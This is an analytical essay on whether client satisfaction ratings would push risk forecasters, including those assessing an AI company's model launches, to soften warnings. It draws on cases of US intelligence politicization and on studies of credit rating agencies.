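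Kerbel and Olcott, in *Synthesizing with Clients, Not Analyzing for Customers*, went further in 2010. They wanted analysts to behave like lawyers or financial advisers, who accept a client's goal and argue, hard if necessary, about how to reach it. Information would be valuable to the extent that the client could use it. As a model, they cite a conversation in which Secretary of State Madeleine Albright asked the analyst Thomas Fingar what to do about a country in the Middle East. Fingar replied that analysts don't do policy. Albright insisted that she wanted to know what he thought, though she didn't promise to follow his advice.

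They also answer the fear of suppressed warnings by arguing that analysts already warn too often. A false alarm does an analyst little harm, they say, while an official loses something just by calling a meeting about it. An analyst whose standing with the client was at stake would choose warnings more carefully. With the ratings in the earlier example, a deduction of 0.04 points would stop forecasters from raising risks below 1%, which the company doesn't need to hear about. So a client rating could cure excessive warning in theory, but even a slightly larger deduction would suppress warnings the company needs.

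In 1976 the Senate's Church Committee complained that clients almost never evaluated the analysis they received. Kerbel and Olcott think it unrealistic to expect busy officials to go back and grade it, and would prefer a continuing conversation with them. Brian Holmes, a dean at the National Intelligence University, proposes something much closer to a client satisfaction rating in The Strategy Bridge's *Feedback Driven Decisions and the Evolution of Intelligence Analysis*. He would require clients to rate each report electronically and would give analysts summary figures such as the percentage of under secretaries who found it insightful. He wants to use the scores to improve the reports and does not propose basing anyone's appraisal on them.

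Analysts themselves may welcome more feedback. After 19 years in the profession, Mohr (2023) calls intelligence analysis a customer-service business in *Toward a More Constructive Conversation between Policymakers and Intelligence Analysts*. Mohr asks officials to comment more, but also tells them that analysts are not there to agree with them.

### The 1990 estimate on Yugoslavia

Defenders of closer ties can cite a warning that was mostly right and had almost no effect. On October 18, 1990, the US intelligence agencies issued the estimate *Yugoslavia Transformed*. The State Department's *The Breakup of Yugoslavia, 1990–1992* quotes its main judgement that "Yugoslavia will cease to function as a federal state within a year". The analysts thought the country would probably dissolve within two years, expected bitter violence between its communities, and saw little that the United States or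 its allies could do to preserve it. Croatia and Slovenia declared independence in June 1991.

*Unheeded Warning of War* (Treverton and Miles, 2015) reconstructs what happened from documents and interviews. Marten van Heuven, the senior intelligence officer for Europe, commissioned the estimate in the spring of 1990. The first drafter concluded that the Yugoslavs would muddle through, because collapse was too dark a prospect for them to allow. Van Heuven, who had visited Belgrade in the meantime, was unconvinced and gave the job to someone else. The final version was much bleaker, and no agency dissented.

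The analysts expected fighting in Kosovo that did not break out, misjudged how fast the country would descend into civil war, and said too little about Bosnia. But they correctly predicted that Serbia's attempts to dominate the federation would drive Croatia and Slovenia to leave, and that European governments would talk about unity while accepting the break-up.

Somebody soon leaked the estimate to the *New York Times*. The American ambassador in Belgrade feared that it would fulfil itself, and van Heuven recalled that senior officials found it overblown. Treverton and Miles give four reasons why it did not change policy:

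- The drafters had too little contact with officials to know what they needed, and those officials were busy with the Soviet Union and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. James Dobbins of the State Department said that even a certain crisis would have seemed a problem for later if it was a year away.
- Two of the most senior readers, Brent Scowcroft and Lawrence Eagleburger, knew Yugoslavia well and may have been reluctant to believe that it was finished.
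- The estimate offered nothing to do. David Gompert, a White House official, had wanted "some course of action the consequences of which would not be horrible".
- Officials still saw the region in Cold War terms. To them "self-determination" had meant freedom from Moscow, and they were slow to see what it would mean inside Yugoslavia.

Van Heuven answered that judging policy was not the drafters' job, and that they would probably have lost their unanimity if they had added options. Options might not have helped, because Dick Cheney, then secretary of defense, did not consider Yugoslavia important enough to justify military intervention.

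The case supports closer contact, since a few conversations might have produced a more useful estimate, but it is much weaker support for client ratings. Gompert said he learned little from the estimate, and others disdained it, so clients would probably have rated it poorly. They might well have given a better rating to the rejected first draft, which fitted the existing policy of keeping Yugoslavia together. The drafters could have learned from written comments to include options, but a score alone would have shown them only that clients disliked a forecast that turned out to be largely right.

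### How agencies collect clients' opinions

*How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) describes three tests that agencies have used: whether the analysis met professional standards, whether its judgements were accurate, and whether it made a difference to a decision. Riehle cites the Yugoslavia estimate as work that did well on standards and accuracy but had little impact. Clients can judge impact best, though they can also judge timeliness and relevance, which are among the professional standards.

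American intelligence agencies collect clients' opinions in several ways. They attach forms to reports, asking readers whether the report was timely and useful and whether they used it in a decision. Briefers watch senior officials' reactions and take their questions back to the analysts. Liaison officers interview decision makers once a year, and the office of the Director of National Intelligence surveys clients across the government. In 1993 President Clinton ordered a review of the federal government, and the reviewers recommended that the intelligence agencies become more responsive to "customers" by appointing an ombudsman and setting up a system to track customers' needs. The public cannot tell whether this happened, because the Director of Central Intelligence refused to give congressional auditors the documents.

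Few clients fill in the forms, and Riehle finds that those who do tend to be the most or least satisfied. In person, officials comment most often when they are unhappy. In a 2015 survey, only 15% of respondents had seen a report from the Office of Naval Intelligence. Riehle once wrote a report, saw an operation that matched it exactly a few days later, and never learned whether the two were connected.

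A low response rate can make a good warning look bad. Suppose 36 people receive one. Thirty think it solid and would rate it 4 out of 5, two admire it and would rate it 5, and four are furious about the delay it causes and would rate it 1. The average of all 36 ratings is 3.7. If all six people with strong feelings reply but only three of the other thirty do, the average drops to 2.9. An AI company could avoid this by requiring everyone on the launch team to respond, though the team would still have a stake in the launch. Requiring responses is easier with a dozen colleagues than with readers across a government.

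### When a client should want bad news

A launch team that suffers when a release goes wrong, and will need more forecasts for its next release, has reason to reward a forecaster who tells it the truth. This is a reply to the argument that client ratings suppress warnings, which depends on clients marking down information that could save them from disaster. The reply is economic theory, and its strength depends on how much of the harm from a disaster the client expects to bear.

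Take the earlier costs of 1 unit for a delay and 100 for a disaster that the delay would prevent. Let k be the share of the disaster's cost that the client expects to bear. It depends on how much of the damage falls on the client, and on the chance that the disaster comes to light, and people trace it to the launch, while the client is still in the job. If the risk is p, the client gains from a warning when

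100 × p × k > 1.

At a 12% risk, k only needs to be a little over 8%, so a launch team that believed the forecaster would want the warning even if it expected to bear only a tenth of the cost. If the team thought the risk was 3%, k would have to exceed a third. At a true risk of 2%, k would have to exceed a half, although the company as a whole should still prefer to wait. The reply is therefore strongest for large risks that both sides recognize.

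A client that expects to use a forecaster again can have reason to tolerate even a warning it would rather not have had. Suppose k is 25%, because the client bears half of the damage and half of all disasters surface before it moves on. A warning about a 2% risk then leaves the client half a unit worse off, since it loses 1 unit by delaying and would have lost only 0.5 on average by launching. But if it punishes the forecaster, it may hear no more warnings of any kind. Suppose one in ten later forecasts reveals a 12% risk, and the rest reveal nothing that would justify a delay. By delaying over the 12% risk, the client loses 1 unit but avoids an average loss of 3, a net gain of 2, so honest forecasting is worth an average of 0.2 units per forecast. The client is therefore better off accepting the unwelcome warning if it expects at least three more forecasts.

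Many clients don't stay that long. Gates had heard that American assistant secretaries stayed in office for 21 months on average. Such a client would receive seven forecasts at a rate of one every three months, and should tolerate the unwelcome warning if it was among the first four. Tolerating it would never be worthwhile if the client received only one major forecast a year. Mohr points out that analysts often outlast their clients, so an honest analyst could still build a reputation with one official after another if those officials hear about the earlier work.

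Visible outcomes matter just as much, because a launch team can reward a forecaster for a correct warning only if it learns that the warning was correct. The team is unlikely to learn this when the harm is slow and untraceable, or when the company heeded the warning. The reply therefore holds best for frequent forecasts about large, sudden harms, made for people who will still be in charge when the harm appears. AI companies that release several models a year meet the condition of frequency better than most governments do.

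Even then, a client may want candor only in private. A launch team could appreciate being told privately about a 12% risk and still resent seeing the same figure in a report to the executive who can stop the launch.

### Where the two sides disagree

Kent thought that dependence on clients would change what analysts concluded. Gates and Davis think that, with proper safeguards, closeness to clients mainly changes which questions analysts answer and whether anyone reads the answers. Mohr behaved as they would hope, politely resisting an officer who wanted analysis to match the command's objectives. Distance doesn't guarantee neutrality either. Gates recalls that when Secretary of State Alexander Haig blamed the Soviet Union for international terrorism, analysts set out to prove him wrong, and their early drafts left out well-documented indirect Soviet support for terrorists. The earlier experiments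 on affiliation and private judgement favor Kent's view that dependence changes conclusions, though the participants were not career analysts.

Defenders of client ratings also expect clients' regret to deter forecasters from false reassurance, since a client who suffers from it will stop trusting whoever gave it. In the case of Yugoslavia, the regret came late. Robert Hutchings, who handled European affairs at the White House, later called the decision to wait a mistake. Cheney said in 2000 that it had been a mistake to insist that Yugoslavia stay united. By then the administration had been out of office for seven years, so its opinion could no longer help or harm the analysts who had warned it.

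Client satisfaction also looks better by default if nobody can score accuracy on rare harms. Riehle reports that American reviewers usually leave accuracy out when they grade analysis because it is so hard to determine. General Martin Herem, the commander of Estonia's defense forces, reportedly told his intelligence chief that failure was part of the job description. If the chief warned of war and the country mobilized, people would call a peaceful outcome a false alarm, even if the mobilization had deterred the enemy. Supporters of accuracy scoring reply that forecasters can make smaller, more frequent predictions that reviewers can check.

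Both sides accept that distance can reduce influence, but they disagree about how much and about whether closeness always restores it. Kent came to believe that analysts who tried too hard for influence would lose it, because officials would see them as one more advocate for a policy. A launch team could likewise learn to discount a forecaster who depends on its approval. Most of the remedies Gates and Davis recommend, such as daily contact, early notice of bad news and temporary postings with the client, don't require clients to rate forecasters. A company could seat its forecasters beside the launch team and have someone else appraise their work.

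## Evidence from intelligence analysis

Kent thought that analysts who depended on their clients would bend their conclusions to suit them. The history of the US intelligence agencies offers a partial test of this, because inquiries, leaks and memoirs have revealed how analysts behaved when powerful clients wanted a particular answer. Four especially well-known disputes concern enemy numbers in Vietnam in 1967, Iraq's weapons in 2002, foreign interference in the 2020 election, and the dismissal of senior intelligence officers in 2025. Clients' wishes probably changed some of the analysts' reports, though often toward alarm. In the 2025 case, the senior officers were dismissed after their analysts reported what they believed.

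### Why leaders press analysts, and how

Joshua Rovner, a political scientist, argues in *Fixing the Facts* that politicization usually begins with a leader overselling a policy. The leader stakes personal credibility on a threat and then needs the analysts to agree. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee 2026) adopts this theory to explain several kinds of politicization. If the theory is right, pressure should grow after a leader commits publicly, since changing course is easy before then. By the same reasoning, a launch team would mind a warning more once the company had announced a release date.

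Curlee is a former CIA analyst who worked in the White House under President Biden and at the start of President Trump's second term, and is now a severe critic of the Trump administration. In her account, the crudest kind of politicization is a direct demand for a different conclusion. In Baghdad in March 2005, a general took her seat, deleted a graph that showed attacks rising, and told her to print the rest for a call with the president, which she did. Leaders can also leave the analysis unchanged but publicize only the reports that suit them, or punish analysts for their past conclusions.

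Curlee thinks indirect politicization is the hardest kind to prove, because nobody gives an order. Leaders show what they want through the questions they keep asking and the people they admit to meetings. Pillar, in *The Perils of Politicization*, argues that most politicization works this way. Pillar spent 28 years at the CIA and found that direct pressure was uncommon and often failed, since it offended analysts who knew they were in the right. Analysts usually know what officials want without being told, because officials defend their policies in public. They also know that they may get a biting remark or lose access if they deliver an unwelcome report.

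A weak preference can have a large effect because the evidence is often ambiguous. In August 1964, analysts at the National Security Agency had to decide from unclear intercepts whether North Vietnamese boats had attacked two American destroyers. A historian at the agency later called the question an "analytic coin toss". The Johnson administration wanted to announce an attack, and the analysts concluded that there had been one, though later research suggests they were wrong.

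Pillar also describes managers who ask harder questions about unwelcome drafts and send more of them back. Suppose analysts write 100 reports, half of them unwelcome to the client, and three managers must approve each one. If every manager approves 90% of the welcome reports and 80% of the unwelcome ones, about 36 welcome and 26 unwelcome reports reach the client. The unwelcome share falls from 50% to 41% without anyone changing the text of a report.

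### Enemy numbers in Vietnam, 1967

In 1967 the Johnson administration and the US military command in Vietnam wanted to show progress to a public losing patience with the war. Samuel Adams, a CIA analyst, believed the enemy had more people under arms than the command, led by General William Westmoreland, was willing to report. The command pressed intelligence officers for a lower count.

The two sides compromised on which forces to count. According to Pillar, the final estimate left out certain militias that the intelligence officers had wanted to include. This kept the total, the number most people would quote, below a figure that the command was determined not to exceed. Readers could find a fuller picture only in the footnotes and back pages. Curlee writes that the scale of the Tet Offensive, the enemy's surprise attack a few months later, exposed the suppressed numbers.

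Of the four cases, this one offers the strongest evidence of suppression. The analysts had a definite view, the client wanted a lower number, and the headline figure was lower. An honest analyst might still have left part-time militias out of a count of soldiers, and a large offensive is only indirect evidence of how many militia members there were. But it is suspicious that the command had a ceiling in mind while the negotiators were deciding whom to count.

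The forecaster in the running example could do something similar. If 9 of the 12 percentage points came from people using stolen accounts, the forecaster could define "misuse" to exclude them, report 3%, and discuss stolen accounts in an appendix. Every number would be correct, but the launch team would see the 3% it expected.

An earlier dispute over Vietnam involved milder pressure. In 1962 the intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union probably would not put nuclear missiles in Cuba. The mistake damaged CIA director John McCone's standing in the Kennedy White House. A few months later, McCone sent back a pessimistic draft about Vietnam and told the analysts to heed more hopeful officials. They revised it. The situation then deteriorated, as they had first predicted, and McCone apologized to them.

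According to Pillar, McCone interfered because the agency had lost favor with its client, so the episode is more relevant to client ratings than a general's order is. But the White House had good reason to lose confidence in the agency after its mistake on Cuba. A client satisfaction rating would rightly have fallen too, and the lower rating could then have made the agency less willing to give the next warning.

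### Iraq's weapons, 2002

In the autumn of 2002, members of Congress asked for an intelligence estimate of Iraq's weapons before voting on whether to authorize a war. The agencies prepared it in a hurry and judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. According to Lawfare, it became apparent within a year of the 2003 invasion that the supposed stockpile did not exist, and President George W. Bush set up a commission to find out how the agencies had gone wrong.

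The client wanted a case for war, so the unwelcome message would have been reassuring. It is hard to say that analysts suppressed it, because most of them, like many people outside the government, believed that Iraq had the weapons.

Two official inquiries examined whether officials had tried to make analysts change their judgements about Iraq's weapons. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2004 that it had found no evidence of this, and the presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reached the same conclusion in 2005. The commission added that analysts had worked in a climate that did little to encourage doubts about the prevailing view.

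Pillar, then the senior intelligence officer for the region, thinks that looking for direct pressure on analysts misses most of what happened. He argues that analysts knew the administration was set on war, and that this was almost certainly one reason they did not ask harder questions about Saddam Hussein's behavior. The administration also asked repeatedly for links between Iraq and al-Qaida. Even if analysts answered each request carefully, the amount of material they produced suggested that such links existed. Curlee adds that Pentagon officials sent raw reports to senior leaders outside the normal channels, and that the public heard disputed claims while the analysts' dissents remained secret.

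The inquiries and Pillar can both be right, since analysts can know what would please the White House without an official saying anything improper. But Pillar's explanation is hard to test, because nobody can observe what the same analysts would have written for a president who did not want a war. It also moves some of the blame from Pillar's own profession to the politicians.

The two issues are useful to compare because the same administration had a strong preference on both. Analysts fought the administration over the link with al-Qaida, where they thought it was wrong. They resisted much less over the weapons, where the evidence was thin and they already tended to agree with the administration. Pillar thinks the first fight also made them less willing to fight again. This difference fits the theory that wanting to please the client influences subjective judgements most.

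### The 2020 election

Barry Zulauf was the ombudsman to whom analysts in any US intelligence agency could complain about bias. In late 2020 he investigated the agencies' work on foreign interference in that year's election. He concluded that there had been politicization "from above and below", and sent his findings to the Senate Intelligence Committee in January 2021.

The analysts who studied Russia saw clear and credible evidence that it was trying to influence the election. They told Zulauf that managers slowed their reports or did not want to take them to clients because earlier ones had been poorly received. In one case, analysts from across the agencies had broadly agreed on a draft memo. The chair of the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for all the agencies, then rewrote it to open with what they did not know. The chair defended this as good practice.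 Richard Grenell, the acting director of national intelligence, held the memo up for weeks, and Zulauf thought the editing during that time looked politically motivated. The final memo differed sharply from what the agencies were reporting elsewhere.

The pressures were more complicated on China. The next director, John Ratcliffe, believed that Chinese actions were intended to affect the election, and insisted on adding material about them to a later assessment. Many analysts considered the result an outrageous misrepresentation of their work. But the Washington Examiner's *Intelligence analysts downplayed Chinese election influence to avoid supporting Trump policies* emphasized the finding that some China analysts had been reluctant to put their work forward because they disagreed with the administration and did not want to help it.

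When two senior officers wrote a memo with an alternative view of China, CIA managers pressed officers at the council to withdraw their support for it. Some of these officers were on loan from the CIA and would eventually have to return. Here the threat to careers came from colleagues who feared how the memo might affect policy, while the director wanted such views heard. The Washington Times (2021) reported that Ratcliffe agreed with the council's analysts that the CIA had politicized intelligence, and that he also complained that the Russia and China teams used different words for the same behavior.

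Officials said they were trying to present the intelligence so that the administration would read it, an explanation Gates might have recognized. None of them told Zulauf that an edit had an explicitly political purpose. Zulauf did not interview Grenell, who had left by then, so the account of the delayed memo lacks his side.

Zulauf also had reviewers check the published reports from January to October 2020 against the agencies' analytic standards, and they found no evidence of politicization. Zulauf did find signs of it in the behind-the-scenes editing, where he had expected them. An AI company that read only its forecasters' finished reports could therefore miss slanting that it would notice by comparing successive drafts.

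### The dismissals of 2025

In late January 2025, the White House asked the National Intelligence Council whether Venezuela's government was directing the criminal gang Tren de Aragua. A positive answer would help the administration use the Alien Enemies Act to deport people it accused of belonging to the gang. The act, a law from 1798, covers citizens of a country that is at war with the United States or invading it. The council concluded in late February that the gang was probably not acting on the government's orders. FBI analysts agreed, but thought that some Venezuelan officials were helping gang members to migrate.

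In CSIS's *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, Harding gives a timeline of what happened next, based on press reports. President Trump invoked the act on March 15, and the *New York Times* reported the council's conclusion five days later. On March 24 Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence (DNI), emailed the council's chair, telling him to "rethink" the assessment. On April 3 Kent reportedly sent another email asking for rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS". The council finished a new version on April 7. It had more context and nuance, according to Reuters, but the same basic conclusion. In May, Gabbard removed the acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof.

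The timing fits Rovner's theory, since the reported demands came after Trump had acted on the opposite claim and the press had exposed the disagreement. Harding also offers an innocent explanation for the first request. New interviews with detained migrants had come in since February, and officials often ask analysts to revisit an old conclusion. The April email is harder to explain that way. Gabbard's office called the *Times* report on the emails "false and fabricated".

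The second dismissal followed a preliminary finding by the Defense Intelligence Agency that American air strikes in June 2025 had set Iran's nuclear program back by only a few months. Trump had said the strikes "obliterated" it. Iran International's *Pentagon intelligence chief ousted after Iran strike assessment* (2025) links this disagreement to the removal of the agency's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, on August 22. Task & Purpose reported that the only reason given was a "loss of confidence". In *Statement of Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner* (2025), Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, accused the administration of treating intelligence as a loyalty test. However, Military Times (2025) noted that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also fired the chief of the Navy Reserve and a Navy SEAL commander, so the Iran report may not have been the whole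 explanation.

The administration says it is removing bias. According to Colorado Politics' *Gabbard purges ‘Biden holdovers’ on National Intelligence Council* (2025), Gabbard's officials cited whistleblower complaints that Collins had deliberately undermined Trump's agenda. They said moving the council into Gabbard's office would prevent politicization. According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, the office said it had fired the two analysts for opposing Trump but gave no examples. Harding finds the allegations against them extremely difficult to believe. If the complaints were accurate, Gabbard had grounds to act against biased analysts. But colleagues could still conclude that a reputation for opposing the president was enough to end a career.

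Neither case shows analysts suppressing a warning. The council kept its conclusion after officials pressed it to reconsider, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had already made its assessment when Hegseth fired Kruse. Any suppression would appear in later reports, written by people who had seen what happened to their superiors. Curlee believes this has occurred and blames it for the White House's apparent surprise when Iran was willing to close the Strait of Hormuz in the war that followed. She does not identify a particular forecast that analysts withheld.

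More recent evidence is consistent with this fear but does not prove it. The CIA's ombudsman surveys analysts every year. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026) quotes a report in *The Atlantic* that the number of employees worried about political influence on analysis had risen significantly since Trump returned to office. The survey is voluntary, the agency has not published the results, and it is unclear how many people answered.

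Gabbard resigned in June 2026. The next month, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that her former office had let about 200 people go under her and an acting successor, and had put the top official overseeing the council on leave. *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) reports that the CIA stopped writing assessments jointly with the council in 2025 and had resumed some of this work by November 2026, and attributes the problems to tension between Gabbard's office and the CIA. Officials may therefore be getting fewer joint warnings partly because the two agencies fell out, even if no analyst has softened a warning.

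### Accusations from both sides

The political scientist Richard Betts observes that analysts and officials often accuse each other of politicization when they disagree about a conclusion. In a current example from the Washington Times (2026), Democrats cite the administration's reaction to the Tren de Aragua assessment as politicization, while conservatives cite a January 2017 assessment that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election.

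The conservatives' complaint has some support. In 2025 Ratcliffe, by then head of the CIA, released a review of how the agencies had produced the 2017 assessment. The reviewers criticized the assessment's compressed timetable and the heavy involvement of agency heads. Curlee accepts that the review identified real problems, but points out that the Senate Intelligence Committee had endorsed the assessment with support from both parties. In February 2026 Ratcliffe ordered 19 reports retracted or substantially revised, and the CIA (2026) announced that they had not been independent of political considerations. Curlee regards these retractions as part of the attack on analysts.

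Even people who worked at the same agency disagree about old cases. Gates faulted the analysts' work on Soviet support for terrorism, while Pillar describes the resulting estimate as a laborious compromise that let the Reagan administration claim the analysts' support. Both accounts may be true, but anyone counting cases of politicization would have to decide who politicized this one.

Officials also have good reasons to challenge analysts. In *Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations*, Davis writes that analysts who call something unlikely often mean the odds are about three to one against it, and then move on. An official with a policy at stake may reasonably want to know more about a one-in-four chance. Davis warns analysts against claiming politicization whenever someone questions their conclusions, and thinks a manager who tightens standards on a sensitive subject is rarely politicizing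 the work.

Pillar would answer that managers tighten standards mainly for unwelcome reports. An organization could check this by counting how often managers send back welcome and unwelcome drafts of similar quality. An AI company could instead count how often someone orders a test repeated after a good result and after a bad one. A large difference would be evidence of bias.

It is unclear how common the problem is. Zulauf wrote in 2021 that the agencies' surveys and evaluations showed politicization to be rare. Surveys would miss much of what Pillar describes, since analysts may not notice that they are adjusting their judgements. But a voluntary survey may also attract people with grievances. Tompkins (2025), in *Addressing Politicization in Intelligence*, sees no clear line between serving clients' priorities and giving in to them. He observes that over fifteen years of the agencies'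 annual threat assessments, the prominence of subjects such as climate change and immigration has followed the interests of those in power. He presents this as anecdotal, and considers some of the adjustment appropriate.

### Which way the reports moved

These cases are better evidence that analysts conform to what their clients want than that they generally lean toward reassurance, because clients did not always want good news. The command in Vietnam wanted lower estimates of enemy strength, and the Trump administration wanted to hear that little was left of Iran's nuclear program. But the Bush administration wanted Iraq assessed as a larger threat, and a finding that Venezuela was directing the gang would also have meant a larger threat. In the 1970s the Nixon and Ford administrations pressed for more alarming estimates of Soviet weapons.

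A launch team with a fixed date is more like the command in Vietnam, because its plans look better if the danger is small. An executive who wants to justify a larger safety budget or tighter limits on a competitor could be closer to the Bush administration.

### From dismissal to satisfaction scores

In the four disputes, officials used direct pressure, delay, access and dismissal, which are stronger or more visible than a disappointing survey result. None of the disputes depended on a satisfaction score. In 2021 Zulauf did name performance evaluations, assignments and travel as ways an agency could push analysts toward a conclusion. He was describing what agencies have the power to do, and did not report that anyone had used an evaluation this way in 2020.

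Pillar comes closest to describing a client rating. He writes that intelligence services, at every level, commonly measure success by how much officials appreciate and use their reports, and that compliments from senior officials are prized. Judging from his long career, he says those compliments are "highly correlated" with how well a report supports current policy, but he gives no figures. If he is right, a formal client rating would partly measure agreement with that policy.

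Tompkins, who works in federal intelligence, suggests that when a conclusion is unwelcome, analysts can list signs to watch for instead of stating it, which may make the report "palatable enough to survive". He wants the evidence to reach the client, but leaving out the conclusion is shading if the analysts are confident of it. A forecaster could do the same by replacing the 12% estimate with a list of indicators of misuse.

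Historians and journalists also tend to study cases where something went wrong. They have less reason to write about an unwelcome estimate that officials complained about and analysts published unchanged. The agencies' bleak forecast for Yugoslavia in 1990 ran against American policy, and they issued it without dissent. Unless we know how many reports were like that one, we can't tell from these disputes how often officials' displeasure changes a conclusion.

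A score might influence analysts less than a threat of dismissal because they have less to lose. But it could do more damage over time, since analysts would get one after every report and would be less likely to feel the indignation that helps them resist an order. To find out, an agency could give the same evidence to two groups of analysts, let clients grade only one group, and compare what the groups wrote. None of the four disputes includes such a comparison.

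## Evidence from other professions that depend on clients

Studies of finance and environmental auditing come closer to comparing experts whom a client could reward with similar experts whom it could not. This is because people in these fields issue thousands of dated reports that others can check later. In most of these studies, the reports moved in the direction the client wanted. But accuracy also helped the experts' careers, and most of them, unlike risk forecasters, did not work for the same company as their client.

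### When borrowers began to pay for their own ratings

A credit rating agency grades debt by how likely the borrower is to repay it, with AAA as the safest grade. The grades affect which debts pension funds may buy and how much interest borrowers pay. Moody's, S&P and Fitch do at least 95% of the corporate bond rating business, according to Penn State's *For credit rating agencies, reputation matters*.

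Investors used to pay for credit ratings, but since the 1970s the big agencies have used the *issuer-pays model*, in which the borrower pays the agency to rate its debt. Borrowers want high ratings, so the agency's client has a stake in the result, much as a launch team has a stake in the risk forecast.

Moody's began charging borrowers for ratings in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P while only Moody's charged borrowers. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up by a full category. It saved the typical borrower about $51,000 a year in interest, in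 1974 dollars.

S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade. A general loosening of standards would have raised ratings on other bonds too. However, issuers who pay an agency may also tell it more about their business, so some of the higher ratings could have been better informed. The comparison also depends on one switch by one agency.

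### Ratings before the 2008 crisis

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities, and bundled many of those securities again into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO divides its investors into layers. The bottom layer takes the first losses, and the top layer loses money only after losses wipe out the layers below it. The rating agency decided how large the top layer could be and still receive a AAA rating.

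A US Senate subcommittee investigated the credit rating agencies for two years. Its report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, named the payment system as one significant cause of inaccurate ratings, because the banks that arranged these deals could threaten to take their business elsewhere. In July 2007, months after house prices had begun to collapse, the agencies started downgrading the securities in large numbers. The subcommittee's staff thought these downgrades were perhaps "the immediate trigger for the financial crisis" (Insurance Journal, 2011).

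Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined how one of the top credit rating agencies rated 916 CDOs. The agency used a model to calculate how much of each deal could be rated AAA, and its staff could then adjust the result. According to a 2009 draft of the paper, 84% of the adjustments enlarged the AAA layer, and on average that layer took up 12.1 percentage points more of the deal than the model implied.

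The agency made the largest upward adjustments to the deals that did worst in the model. In the bottom fifth, 42.6% of the average deal qualified for AAA under the model, but the agency rated 69.4% AAA. In the top fifth, about 85% qualified and the agency added almost nothing. Griffin and Tang found that legitimate reasons, such as insurance or an experienced manager, did not explain the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades later, so the staff do not seem to have known of strengths that were left out of the model. If the agency had followed its model and its own default standards, it would have rated the AAA layers BBB on average, eight steps lower.

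The data do not show why anyone made an adjustment. Some staff may have believed the model was too harsh on unusual deals. But the pattern is what one would expect if banks needed an AAA layer of a certain size and the agency found a way to provide it. A risk forecaster also applies judgement to test results. An AI company could look for the same pattern by recording what the tests alone imply and counting how often the final judgement is more reassuring.

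### When a downgrade costs the client money

A more recent study measures how much agencies hold back when a downgrade would cost the client money. Some loans tie the borrower's interest rate to its credit rating in steps. Under a 2005 loan to the Walt Disney Company, for example, a cut from A+ to A would not have changed the interest rate, but a cut from A to A- would have raised it slightly, costing Disney up to about $225,000 a year.

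In *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, Herpfer and Maturana (2025) use these steps to compare downgrades that cost the same borrower different amounts. When the cost was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade in a given quarter fell by 0.67 percentage points, or 26% of the average rate. The downgrades that did happen came later. The effect was larger when the client was especially profitable for the agency.

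These downgrades resemble unwelcome warnings because they hurt the client as soon as the expert issues them. Herpfer and Maturana also tested several innocent explanations, including that borrowers facing an expensive downgrade hide bad news from the agency. But the effect persisted after a sharp fall in commodity prices, when everyone could see which companies were in trouble. They acknowledge that each test result, taken alone, could have another explanation, and nobody can observe what the agencies privately believed.

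The agencies' behavior stayed about the same from 2001 to 2016, despite a financial crisis and public disgrace. Moody's and S&P each reached a large settlement with the US government and again promised accurate ratings, but the researchers found no sign that the effect weakened afterward. If those promises didn't change how the agencies treated paying clients, a written promise of independence is unlikely to make risk forecasters much more independent.

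### Promotions at Moody's

Those studies treat each agency as a single actor. *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies* (2018) looks at what happened to individual analysts at Moody's. Kisgen, Nickerson and colleagues collected analysts' names and job titles from more than 40,000 reports on corporate debt published between 2002 and 2011. They counted a new job title as a promotion. If a name stopped appearing, they searched LinkedIn for where the person had gone, and left out those who had moved to more prestigious jobs elsewhere. The final data cover 177 analysts and 1,843 companies.

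The researchers gave each analyst two yearly scores from 0 to 2, one for accuracy and one for pessimism. Analysts earned one accuracy point if share prices reacted strongly to their rating decisions, and another if S&P often moved its own ratings toward theirs. They earned one pessimism point for downgrading companies that S&P did not downgrade, and another if their ratings were usually lower than a statistical model's predictions when the two differed. The researchers then looked at the analysts' careers in the following year.

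| Score in the previous year | Promoted, by accuracy | Left, by accuracy | Promoted, by pessimism | Left, by pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.9% | 9.1% | 16.1% | 4.7% |
| 1 | 14.4% | 4.9% | 15.5% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 18.9% | 2.2% | 6.9% | 8.7% |

Moody's promoted accurate analysts more often and pessimistic ones less often. In a model that included both scores and adjusted for rank and year, an extra point of accuracy multiplied the odds of a better career outcome by 1.81, while an extra point of pessimism multiplied them by 0.56. One point of pessimism therefore roughly cancelled out one point of accuracy, since 1.81 × 0.56 is about 1.01.

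Moody's promoted accurate analysts less often when they were also pessimistic. It promoted 36.1% of analysts with the top accuracy score and no sign of pessimism, but 9.6% of those with top scores for both accuracy and pessimism. It promoted 12.2% of analysts who showed no sign of accuracy or pessimism. Some of these groups must be small, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Analysts whose downgrades caused the sharpest falls in share prices were also between 36% and 53% less likely to have a good career outcome, even though a sharp fall suggests that they had told investors something important and new. Companies that Moody's downgraded were about 50% more likely to get a new analyst the following year. But the new analysts did not give more generous ratings, so any company that lobbied for a replacement gained little from it.

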